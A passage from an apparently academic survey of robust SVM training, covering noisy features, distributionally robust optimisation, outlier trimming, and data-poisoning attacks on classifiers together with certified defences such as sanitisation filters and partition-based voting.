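Asimit and colleagues designed two SVMs for noisy features. The single-perturbation SVM assumes that only one feature is noisy, by default the one with the highest variance. It requires each margin constraint to hold with probability α, which for symmetric noise changes the hinge loss to

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + a·|wₖ|).

Here wₖ is the weight on the noisy feature. The suggested value of a is the feature's standard deviation times the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Setting α = 0.5 gives an ordinary SVM, and α = 0.6, the highest value tested, allows for a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, high variance is a questionable sign of noise, since differences between the classes can also make an informative feature vary widely.

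The extreme-empirical-loss SVM replaces the average hinge loss over all examples with the average over the fraction 1 − α of examples with the largest losses, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. With four losses of 0, 0, 0.5 and 3.5 and α = 0.5, the average rises from 1 to 2, and the worst example's weight rises from a quarter to a half. This is the opposite of trimming. The SVM can also be combined with Wasserstein DRO. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) shows that this adds a penalty 1/(1 − α) times as large as the one for the ordinary average.

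The researchers tested both on simulated data with two normally distributed classes. They contaminated 5% or 10% of the examples with randomly labelled points scattered around the middle of the true boundary. The scatter followed either a normal distribution or a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom or 1, and the t distribution with 1 degree of freedom produces extreme outliers. The table shows how far the fitted boundaries were from the true one across 100 datasets of 200 examples each, so lower values are better.

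| Contamination | Ordinary SVM | Extreme-loss | Single-perturbation | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Normal, 5% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Normal, 10% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| t with 5 degrees, 5% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| t with 5 degrees, 10% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| t with 1 degree, 5% | 2.04 | 2.03 | 1.27 | 1.65 |
| t with 1 degree, 10% | 3.25 | 3.28 | 1.85 | 2.15 |

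The extreme-loss SVM did no better than the ordinary one. Asimit and colleagues suggest that the outliers were too extreme for it, but a simpler explanation is that the two methods were nearly identical in these tests. If at least a share α of the examples have zero loss, the average loss over the remaining 1 − α is the ordinary average divided by 1 − α, which has the same effect as dividing C by 1 − α in an ordinary SVM. The ideal boundary misclassifies only about 2% of clean examples, so far more than a tenth of the examples should have had zero loss. Since α was at most 0.1, the method then amounts to raising C from 100 to at most 111.

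The single-perturbation SVM was clearly better on contaminated data. But C was fixed at 100 for every method, so the ordinary SVM had very little regularisation, while the single-perturbation SVM had an extra penalty that could be tuned. A smaller C might have helped the ordinary SVM too. The distance measure is also odd because it multiplies the average error in the boundary's slope by the slope's standard deviation, and does the same for the intercept. A method with large errors in both directions can therefore score well, because they cancel in the average.

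The researchers tuned every method, used a Gaussian kernel and added noise at three levels to the features of ten real datasets. Averaged over the 30 noisy cases, the single-perturbation SVM was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary SVM, and the extreme-loss SVM's accuracy was within 0.03 points of the ordinary SVM's.

They also predicted decisions on mortgage applications. In Maine, the ordinary and single-perturbation SVMs were both 70.8% accurate and the extreme-loss SVM 70.1%. In Vermont, the figures were 90.7%, 91.7% and 90.9%, in the same order. However, lenders turned down only 7.9% of the Vermont test applications, so predicting approval every time would have been 92.1% accurate.

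### Why more regularisation does not stop an outlier

The guarantee applies when the correct data lie within a total distance c of the recorded data. A modest c is enough for small errors, but may not be enough for a few arbitrary points. Suppose we add one bad example, at 25 with a negative label, to the earlier twenty clean examples. The other negative examples are at −1, so c must be at least 26 to cover this error.

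A budget of 26 is far too large for the rest of the data, because an adversary needs only 20 to move all twenty clean examples to the boundary. Against an adversary with a budget of 26, the best choice is w = 0, which makes no predictions.

A smaller penalty does not work either, because the bad example still outweighs the clean ones. The total hinge loss plus c·|w| is lowest at w = −0.04 for any c below 5 and at w = 0 for any c above 5, but classifying the clean examples correctly requires a positive w.

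Stronger regularisation can increase an outlier's effect. The earlier outlier at (0, 25) pulls at right angles to the clean examples. It tilts the boundary by only 2.3 degrees when C = 0.1, but by 51 degrees when C = 0.0016, because every example then pulls with its full force.

Bennouna and Van Parys make the same distinction between noise, which leaves some information in every example, and whole-example corruption, which may leave none. To guard against corruption of a share α of the examples, their method replaces the smallest share α of the losses with the largest possible loss. They acknowledge that this gives badly fitted examples more influence, contrary to the usual practice in robust statistics. They argue that identifying outliers requires assumptions about the clean distribution, which their bound avoids. The bound is valid, but a classifier with a low worst-case bound is not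 necessarily accurate on clean data.

DRO has the same problem. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that outliers can seriously degrade its solutions and that methods based on conditional value-at-risk may amplify them. They keep the norm penalty to protect against changes between training and use, and deal with corrupted training examples separately. Training relies on weighted averages of the features, and their algorithm replaces these with estimates that a small share of arbitrary points cannot move far. If an adversary corrupts a share η of the examples and the clean features have bounded variance in every direction, the error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to √η.

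Regularisation can also cause errors when the data are clean. In the earlier five-point example, a norm penalty with c just above 1 is enough to put the stray positive point on the wrong side of the boundary, which is a mistake if that point is genuine.

### When strong regularisation helps

Strong regularisation helps when errors are random and independent. With a small enough C, the weight vector of an SVM without an offset is proportional to the average of yx, which is why uniform label flips cancel. Independent feature errors with a mean of zero cancel too. If the errors in each feature have a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average over 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of only 0.01 per feature. An outlier does not cancel, since a single example at a distance of 10,000 shifts the same average by 1.

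## Training data from the wrong environment

Random measurement errors tend to average out, but the errors caused by training on examples from the wrong place, time or population do not. Checking the records for mistakes would not reveal the problem, because every value and label can be correct. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on another hospital's patients, or on its own patients from ten years ago.

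### Three kinds of mismatch

A small part of an otherwise nominal training set can come from elsewhere. In covariate shift, the whole set comes from an environment where some feature values are more common than they should be, but the same features still imply the same label. The labelling rule can also differ, so that the same features imply a different label.

Suppose a linear SVM predicts from soil moisture, x, whether a plant will survive. Dry soil has x = −1, moist soil has x = 1 and waterlogged soil has x = 3. In the nominal region, 50% of fields are dry, 40% are moist and 10% are waterlogged. Reeds survive in moist and waterlogged soil, but wheat survives only in moist soil. The SVM minimises the average hinge loss of f(x) = wx + b, with a negligible penalty on w.

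| Plant | Training data | Boundary | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeds | Nominal region | 0 | 0% |
| Reeds | Nominal, plus 6% stray fields under deep water (x = 19), where reeds die | None: predicts death everywhere | 50% |
| Reeds | Wetter region: 10% dry, 50% moist, 40% waterlogged | 0 | 0% |
| Reeds | Hotter region, where reeds survive only in waterlogged soil | 2 | 40% |
| Wheat | Nominal region | 0 | 10% |
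| Wheat | Wetter region: 10% dry, 50% moist, 40% waterlogged | 2, with survival predicted below it | 50% |

The stray fields act like the distant outliers in earlier examples. If they make up only 3% of the training set, the boundary stays at 0.

Covariate shift does no harm with reeds because the model is correctly specified, meaning that some linear classifier fits the labelling rule. The classifier f(x) = x has zero hinge loss on every kind of field, so it remains optimal however common each kind is. The training data must still cover the cases that matter. If the wetter region had no moist fields, the boundary would move to 1, which is where moist fields lie.

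No linear classifier fits the wheat data, so the model is misspecified and must misclassify some fields. The classifier f(x) = x has a hinge loss of 4 on each waterlogged field, and f(x) = 2 − x has a hinge loss of 4 on each dry field. The SVM misclassifies whichever kind of field is rarer in the training data. If it is trained in the wetter region, it misclassifies dry fields, which make up half of the nominal region. The training error is 10% in both regions, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

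A labelling rule that differs between training and deployment harms even a correctly specified model. For example, an SVM trained on data from a hotter region can fit that data perfectly and still have the wrong boundary for the region where it is deployed. More data from the hotter region would not correct the boundary.

### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000, is to weight each training example by

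r(x) = (nominal frequency of x) / (training frequency of x).

The weighted average loss on the training data then equals the average loss on the nominal distribution, apart from sampling error. For wheat in the wetter region, the weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dry fields, 0.8 for moist ones and 0.25 for waterlogged ones. With these weights, the SVM's boundary returns to 0 and its clean error to 10%, the lowest a linear classifier can achieve there.

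Computing the weights requires knowing how common each kind of field is in the nominal region, which can be estimated from that region's features without labels. The weights cannot correct a changed labelling rule, because they alter only how much each example counts.

Large weights also make the result less reliable. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, n divided by the average of r² over the training distribution. In the wetter region that average is 2.8, so 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 350 ordinary ones. If only 1% of the training fields were dry, with 55% moist and 44% waterlogged, they would be equivalent to about 40. Each of the ten or so dry fields would then have a weight of 50, and a single wrong label among them would carry 5% of the total weight. Correcting for the wrong environment therefore makes the classifier more vulnerable to wrong labels.

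Weighting an SVM changes the limit on each example's coefficient from C to C·r(xᵢ), which matters only for examples that violate the margin. If the classifier can separate the training data and C is large, there are no violations, and the solution is the same with or without weights. A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct points, so weights can lose their effect for flexible models generally. Byrd and Lipton (2019) similarly found that importance weights changed neural networks early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. Some forms of regularisation restored part of the effect.

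A flexible model needs the weights less because it can fit one kind of field without fitting another worse. But if it already fits a few unrepresentative dry fields perfectly, increasing their weight will not improve its predictions for other dry fields.

### Training for the worst reweighting

Often nobody knows how frequently each kind of example will occur when the classifier is used. Reweighting forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) therefore train the classifier to minimise its worst-case weighted loss. If its losses on the training examples are ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, this is the largest value of Σ qᵢℓᵢ over the allowed non-negative weights qᵢ, which must sum to 1. The methods differ in which other limits they place on the weights.

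Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each weight at 1/(an), where a is a chosen share of the data. The adversary can raise the weighted loss by moving weight from any example to one with a higher loss, until the second example reaches the cap. All the weight therefore ends up on the share a of examples with the largest losses.

A divergence ball instead limits how unequal the weights can be overall. The χ² version requires the average of ½(nqᵢ − 1)² to be at most ρ. At the optimum, the adversary cannot gain by exchanging weight between two examples, which means that differences in weight must be proportional to differences in loss. If no weight reaches zero, this gives

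nqᵢ = 1 + √(2ρ)·(ℓᵢ − mean loss)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the losses. The worst-case loss is then the mean plus √(2ρ)·s. Here are the relative weights nqᵢ for four examples, with trimming for comparison:

| Loss | Ordinary average | CVaR, a = 0.5 | χ² ball, ρ = 0.19 | Trimming one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
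| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted loss | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.33 |

These weights also multiply each example's influence on the boundary, so under DRO with a χ² ball, a mislabelled example gains influence as its loss grows. In an ordinary SVM, a larger loss does not by itself have this effect, so DRO removes one of the few protections that the hinge loss provides.

The reason to accept this risk is that DRO protects groups nobody has identified. If a group makes up a share a of the n examples, CVaR allows all the weight to go to its members, at 1/(an) each. The group's average loss therefore cannot exceed the CVaR. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the loss of the worst-off group is at most the CVaR, which is at most the χ² worst case with ρ = ½(1/a − 1)². For a group of 10%, ρ is 40.5, which permits very unequal weights.

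If the training data include each example's group, worst-group training can minimise the highest average loss in any group. An isolated outlier then matters less, since it is one of perhaps a hundred examples in its group. A group with many wrong labels remains a problem, because its loss stays high whatever the classifier does, and training keeps emphasising it.

### Outliers and neglected groups

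Trimming discards the examples with the highest losses, while distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives them more weight. The two methods can give opposite answers on the same training set, and we cannot tell from the losses which answer is right.

Suppose a clinic trains a classifier to detect an illness from one blood reading. It has 100 records: 50 healthy patients with a reading of 0, 40 ill patients with a reading of 4, and 10 ill patients with a reading of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier has a fixed weight of 1 and learns only the boundary t, so f(x) = x − t. The hinge loss is 1 − t for each healthy patient if t is below 1, and 0.5 + t for each ill patient with a reading of 0.5.

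An ordinary fit puts the boundary at 1, because the healthy patients outnumber the ten by five to one. There, each of the ten has a loss of 1.5 and everyone else has a loss of zero. Trimming 10% of the records removes exactly those ten, after which any boundary from 1 to 3 has zero loss. CVaR with a = 0.1 minimises the average of the ten worst losses. That average is lowest where the healthy patients' loss, 1 − t, equals the loss of the ten, 0.5 + t, so the boundary is t = 0.25, which classifies all 100 records correctly.

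| Origin of the ten records | Clean error with trimming | Clean error with CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own patients, with an early form of the illness | 10% | 0% |
| A children's ward, in place of ten healthy adults with the same reading | 0% | 10% |

In the first case, trimming misses every patient with the early form. In the second, a reading of 0.5 indicates illness in children but not in the adults the clinic treats, so CVaR raises false alarms for a tenth of the clinic's patients. The training set is identical in both cases, so no algorithm that uses only these readings and labels can be right in both. Labelling each record with the ward it came from would show which case applies.

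Definitions of corruption can hide this choice. Xie and colleagues count examples that occur "too rarely to be useful in training a classifier" as anomalies, so the patients with the early form could qualify.

### DORO

Zhai and colleagues first tested how much outliers harm DRO. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. With all 5,049 training examples, CVaR and χ²-DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between rounds. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable.

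That result alone does not show that the removed examples were outliers, since they may just have been hard. More convincing evidence comes from a second test, in which the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced set. Ordinary training then performed only slightly worse, while both forms of DRO became unstable again and much less accurate.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), trims first and reweights second. For each batch of training examples, it:

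1. computes the losses and sorts them;
2. ignores the share ε with the largest losses;
3. computes the CVaR or χ² worst case on the rest;
4. adjusts the model by one step to reduce it.

DORO never permanently deletes data, so an example it ignores in one batch can be used in a later one. In theory, if the loss has a bounded second moment on clean data, the minimiser's CVaR on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of order √ε. Zhai and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this order in general.

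Their guarantee for the worst-off group is weaker. It bounds the group's loss by the larger of three times the DORO objective and (3σ/a)·√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ is a bound on the root-mean-square loss. With a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 3σ. For the hinge loss, σ must be at least 1 if the guarantee is to cover the classifier f = 0, which has a loss of 1 on every example. The guaranteed limit on the group's loss is then at least 3, which is worse than the loss of that useless classifier.

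The experiments used neural networks on COMPAS and two larger datasets. On CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and on CivilComments-Wilds, whether an online comment is toxic. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the groups in each dataset, with 4 groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the others.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments-Wilds |
|---|---|---|---|
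| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on plain DRO in all six comparisons, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. Plain DRO clearly beat ordinary training only on CelebA, but it also cut average accuracy there from 95% to about 83%. Zhai and colleagues say that DORO consistently improves average accuracy too, but on CelebA the χ² version lowered it from 83.9% to 82.2%.

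A larger reservation is that the researchers needed to know the groups to choose their models. Training did not use group membership, but they picked each final model by its accuracy on the worst-off group in the validation data. They tried several ways of choosing without that information and found none satisfactory. Theory was also little help in choosing the settings. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO worked best with the parameter a set to 25%.

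DORO does not remove the ambiguity in the clinic example either. With ε = 0.1 it ignores all ten doubtful records, as trimming does. With ε = 0.02 it ignores two, emphasises the other eight and keeps the boundary at 0.25. DORO helps when outliers have higher losses than the neglected group and the user can guess how many there are. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a Bayesian form of DRO, which also tends to overemphasise outliers.

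### Using the features to recognise outliers

An assumption about the features can sometimes distinguish outliers from neglected groups when the loss cannot. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) let the training data differ from the nominal distribution in two ways at once. Every example may shift slightly, by ρ on average, and a share ε of the examples may be arbitrary. Their distance measure leaves out the share ε of probability whose removal most reduces the distance, then computes the ordinary Wasserstein distance for the rest. They also assume that the clean data have bounded variance.

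To apply that assumption, the method first computes a rough centre z₀ from trimmed averages. It then gives each training example Z the score

max over ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ₁‖ξ − z₀‖² − λ₂‖ξ − Z‖],

where ℓ(ξ) is the loss at a possible new position ξ, and averages the highest 1 − ε of these scores. Like CVaR, this favours high losses. But if Z is far from the centre, every ξ is far from z₀, from Z or from both, and when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive the penalties push the score down. A distant outlier can therefore fall into the share that the average omits.

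Nietert and colleagues proved that the resulting excess loss is at most proportional to

L·(ρ + √(dε)),

where L is the steepness of the best model's loss and d is the number of dimensions. No method can do better in general. If the loss depends on the data through only k linear combinations, k replaces d. With ε = 0.01, this reduces the second term from 1 for d = 100 to 0.14 for k = 2. However, ρ must also cover sampling error, which in general is of order √d·n^(−1/d). With ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is about 1.6.

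The method was tested on linear regression with ten dimensions and up to 100 examples. A tenth of the data had its features multiplied by 8 and its outcomes by −64. The excess loss was low whenever the assumed corruption rate was at least the true one. The corrupted examples lie far from the centre, which is the easiest case for the method.

Li and colleagues object that as ρ shrinks to zero, the objective becomes a variant of CVaR, which is sensitive to outliers even without any shift. Judging by the scores, this matters most for outliers with ordinary features, such as a mislabelled point near the centre, because the distance penalties barely reduce their influence.

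Li and colleagues propose two tests for any combined method. Without a shift, it should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning, and without outliers, it should reduce to ordinary DRO. In their view, DORO fails the first test because its guarantees rest on unusual assumptions, and nobody has shown that its algorithm comes close to the minimum. Their method, which combines a norm penalty with robust averages of the features, passes both tests. Its error does not grow with the number of features, although the amount of data it needs does.

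Their guarantee covers small changes to the features after training, with labels fixed. It does not cover the shift in the plant example, where half of the reeds die in the nominal region but only a tenth die in the wetter one, because changing the features cannot change those proportions. Preventing the classifier from neglecting a group still requires some form of reweighting.

Bennouna and Van Parys's method, holistic robustness, guards against small errors and corrupted examples, and also lets an adversary reweight the losses within a divergence ball of radius r. With n training examples, the probability that the true loss exceeds the resulting bound for any classifier is at most about exp(−rn), up to a constant factor. They also proved that every other method with this guarantee gives bounds at least as high.

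In a small SVM example with 20 points in one class and 5 in the other, raising r shifted weight towards the smaller class. This is useful if that class is rare only by chance, but raising r also gives more weight to outliers with high loss.

Their main experiment tested share portfolios rather than classifiers. Over ten test periods, portfolios chosen by the method returned 0.95% on average, compared with −0.08% for Wasserstein DRO and −1.09% for a divergence ball alone. The returns had a standard deviation of about 10% and the test periods overlapped, so chance could explain the differences. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) later adapted the method to neural networks and reported state-of-the-art results with little extra computation.

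## Deliberate poisoning and guarantees against it

Poisoned examples, unlike a faulty sensor's readings or another hospital's records, are meant to mislead the classifier, and an attacker can adapt them to whatever defence is in place. A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, so researchers have looked for guarantees that cover all attacks of a given size.

### The poisoner's problem

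Poisoning is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Write D for the clean training set, P for the poison and f_P for the classifier that the defender trains on both. The attacker's problem is to

maximise the clean error of f_P over all permitted choices of P,

where f_P minimises ½‖w‖² + C · (total hinge loss on D and P).

To compare two choices of P, the attacker has to work out what the defender would learn from each, which makes exact solutions impractical. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), tried to find the 20 most damaging label flips among 300 training examples by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Practical attacks are approximations, so the damage they do is a lower limit on what is possible.

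Most studies assume a well-informed attacker. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) let the attacker see the clean training set, the test set and the defender's whole training procedure. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns what was hidden. An attacker who cannot see the training data may also be able to collect and use similar data instead.

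The assumptions about access are more modest. In some studies the attacker can add examples but cannot change or delete existing ones, which may require only a user account. In others the attacker can only change labels, like a spammer who reports legitimate emails as spam to a shared filter. Adding examples resembles malicious noise, and choosing which labels to flip is nasty classification noise.

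### Chosen flips and random flips

In a preliminary study, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM. They also proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities k(xᵢ, xⱼ) between training examples.

Labels enter SVM training through the products yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). If each label flips independently with probability η, the average of this product is multiplied by (1 − 2η)² for two different examples but does not change for an example paired with itself. One defence trains the SVM on these averages. With η = 0.2, it multiplies every off-diagonal entry in the matrix of products by 0.36. Training then penalises large coefficients relatively more, which spreads the weight over more examples.

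An attacker's flips are not independent, however. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the corrected SVM withstood random flips but still suffered greatly when they chose the flips to do damage. Their attack looks for labels that the original classifier would consider badly wrong but that a retrained classifier would fit well. They compared it with random flips on simulated data, with 20 wrong labels among 100 training examples in every case. The test errors were:

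| True boundary | Kernel | No flips | Random flips | Flips furthest from the boundary | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight | Gaussian | 3.2% | 4.0% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved | Linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved | Gaussian | 5.1% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

In the first row, random label flips raise the error by 0.1 percentage points, while chosen flips raise it by 20. Testing an SVM with random label noise is therefore almost no help in predicting how it will perform under attack.

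The researchers then measured what share of the labels had to be flipped to make an SVM no better than guessing on ten real datasets, with 200 training examples from each. For linear SVMs, the average was 42% when the labels were flipped at random and 27% when they were deliberately chosen. For Gaussian kernels, the averages were 27% and 11%. The Gaussian figures probably exaggerate the danger, because randomly flipping 7% of the labels was enough on one dataset, which suggests that the SVM was barely better than guessing before any labels were flipped.

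A later study, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, avoided that problem by tuning each SVM on clean data. Xiao and colleagues took 500 examples from each of five real datasets and flipped up to a fixed share of the labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rose to almost 50% when the flips were chosen adversarially but hardly reached 30% when they were random. Gaussian kernels gave no protection. An attacker who flips labels doesn't need distant examples, whose influence a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian limits, and a flexible boundary can be easier to distort.

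### One planted digit

An attacker who can also choose the features needs far fewer examples. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained linear SVMs on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They then added one mislabelled image and adjusted its pixels to raise the SVM's loss on a separate set of 500 images. In the runs they show, the test error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%.

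Adjusting the mislabelled image made it more damaging and also made it look more like the class named on its label. For instance, the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it resembled a 1. A person checking the labels might therefore find the final image less suspicious than the original.

In a separate experiment on two-dimensional data, the planted example moved to the corner of the allowed region, as the earlier pull argument predicts for a linear kernel.

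The digit result depends on the small training set. The variance between runs was high, and one image among 100 has a large influence when C is 1. When the training set had 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 and a simple filter removed outliers, Koh and colleagues could hardly raise the error by adding 3% poison.

### Removing points far from their class

Filtering the training data before fitting is called data sanitisation. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two filters based on class centres. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average feature vectors of the two classes. The sphere filter keeps a positive example only if

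‖x − μ₊‖ ≤ r,

and the slab filter keeps it only if

|(x − μ₊)·(μ₊ − μ₋)| ≤ s.

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. The same tests apply to negative examples, with the centres exchanged.

Suppose the attacker adds εn examples to n clean ones, and the filter accepts only examples in a fixed region F. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the damage from every possible attack at once. Their argument takes three steps, for a defender who chooses among classifiers with a limited ‖w‖:

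1. The hinge loss is never negative, so the trained classifier's total loss on the clean examples is at most its total loss on the clean examples and the surviving poison together.
2. Training minimises that combined total, so no other permitted classifier g has a lower one.
3. Under g, each poisoned example costs at most the largest loss that g has anywhere in F.

The trained classifier's average loss on the clean examples is therefore at most

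(average clean loss of g) + ε · (largest loss of g in F).

This holds for every g, so the defender can search for the g that gives the lowest bound. The search is a convex problem.

On the earlier data, with ten positive examples at 1 and ten negative ones at −1, a tighter sphere filter gives a stronger guarantee. The function g(x) = x has no loss on the clean examples. If the filter has radius r, a bad negative example can lie as far out as r − 1, where its loss is r, so the bound is εr. With 3% poison and r = 2, the bound is 0.06, and since every mistake has a loss of at least 1, the SVM misclassifies at most 6% of the clean examples. If the filter is loose enough to let in a bad negative example at 25, r is 26 and the bound rises to 0.78, which guarantees only that the SVM misclassifies at most 78% of them.

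This result applies approximately to test error only if the clean training data are representative of the test data and the filter does not remove clean examples that matter. The calculation also needs a clean dataset, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

They first gave the filters the true class centres, which the poison could not affect. Two image datasets were very resistant. One contained the digits 1 and 7, and the other, Dogfish, photographs of dogs and fish described by 2,048 neural-network features. Even with 30% poison, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish.

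The same filters failed on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable. Adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most of those words do little to predict the label. They spread each class out without moving the class centres apart, so the filters have to accept a large region in which an attacker can place poison.

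In practice, the defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, the image datasets still had good certified limits. With 30%, the attack moved the estimated centres, which rotated the slab and let in examples that the original filter would have rejected. The error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish.

### Poison that looks normal

Koh and colleagues tested a wider range of sanitisers against an attacker who plans for them. Besides the sphere and slab filters, they used filters that remove examples with a high training loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker added 3% poison. The attacker had to succeed whichever filter the defender used. The errors of a linear SVM were:

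| Dataset | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29% |

On the Enron emails, 3% is only about 124 messages. The figures for the two image datasets come from one of the paper's three attacks, so they may understate what an attacker could do there.

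The filters failed because they are designed to detect isolated anomalies, whereas a poisoner can coordinate the poisoned examples. A tight cluster gets past the nearest-neighbour filter, as it would get past GEM. The SVM is also more likely to fit a cluster than a single outlier, and once it does, the loss filter misses the poison too, as in the earlier masking example.

Koh and colleagues proved that coordinating the poisoned examples need not weaken an attack. If the filter on an SVM's training data accepts a fixed convex region for each class, the attacker can match the effect of any poison with no more examples, placed at only two locations, one for each class. Deleting exact duplicates does not prevent this, since the attacker can make the copies differ with small random changes.

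Stronger regularisation is also an unreliable defence and can increase the damage. A heavily regularised SVM cannot fit a few poisoned examples with a small local adjustment, so its whole boundary may shift. The earlier outlier at (0, 25) likewise tilted the boundary further as C fell.

Sanitisation still has some value, since these filters stopped the attacks that Koh and colleagues took from earlier papers, which were not designed to evade a defence. The sphere filter was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can move a linear SVM's boundary arbitrarily far. The nearest-neighbour filter added almost nothing. A person might also catch poisoned emails that the five automatic filters miss, by noticing that the words do not form sentences.

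### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A different kind of defence makes no attempt to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how much of the final decision any one example can affect:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Let the k classifiers vote on each new example.

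Adding or removing one training example changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. An outlier like the one at 25, which completely reverses a single linear SVM, now reverses only one of the k classifiers.

Suppose there are 51 parts and a test example gets 40 positive votes and 11 negative ones. Each changed vote narrows the lead of 29 by two. After 14 changes the vote is 26 to 25 and the prediction is still positive, but a fifteenth could reverse it. The prediction is therefore certain to survive any 14 insertions or deletions, whatever the examples contain. In general, with two classes and an odd number of parts, the certificate is

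(winning votes − losing votes) / 2, rounded down.

Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The same vote therefore guarantees safety against only seven altered examples.

This guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of the data, and it applies to each prediction separately. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound covers only the average loss, so it would allow an attacker to reverse the decision on one chosen loan application. The drawback of voting is that each classifier sees only a fraction 1/k of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect with neural networks on MNIST (60,000 training digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images):

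| Data | Parts | Clean error of one classifier | Clean error of the vote | Insertions or deletions that half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 23.0% | 4.2% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50.5% | 6.6% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 43.6% | 29.8% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 64.8% | 44.4% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 76.8% | 55.5% | None |

The method works well on digits because a network can learn something useful from 20 of them. On CIFAR-10 it guarantees very little and loses a lot of accuracy, since nine images are 0.018% of the training set and the vote misclassifies almost 30% of clean images. The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly, and the attacker may choose different poison for each one. One set of poison used against all the test images would usually do less harm.

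If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can do much better by training all the classifiers on shared features, learned from the whole set of images without labels, and splitting up only the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this cut the vote's clean error to 11.0%, and the vote's result on half the test images was guaranteed to withstand 392 flipped labels. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can also add images.

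*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by splitting the data more finely and using each part to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction needs at least m clean examples, then a training set of n examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to n/m and no more. If this unproven limit holds, there may be little room for further improvement, because splitting the data into about n/m parts of m examples each already comes within a constant factor of it, provided that the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible.

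### Adding random flips on purpose

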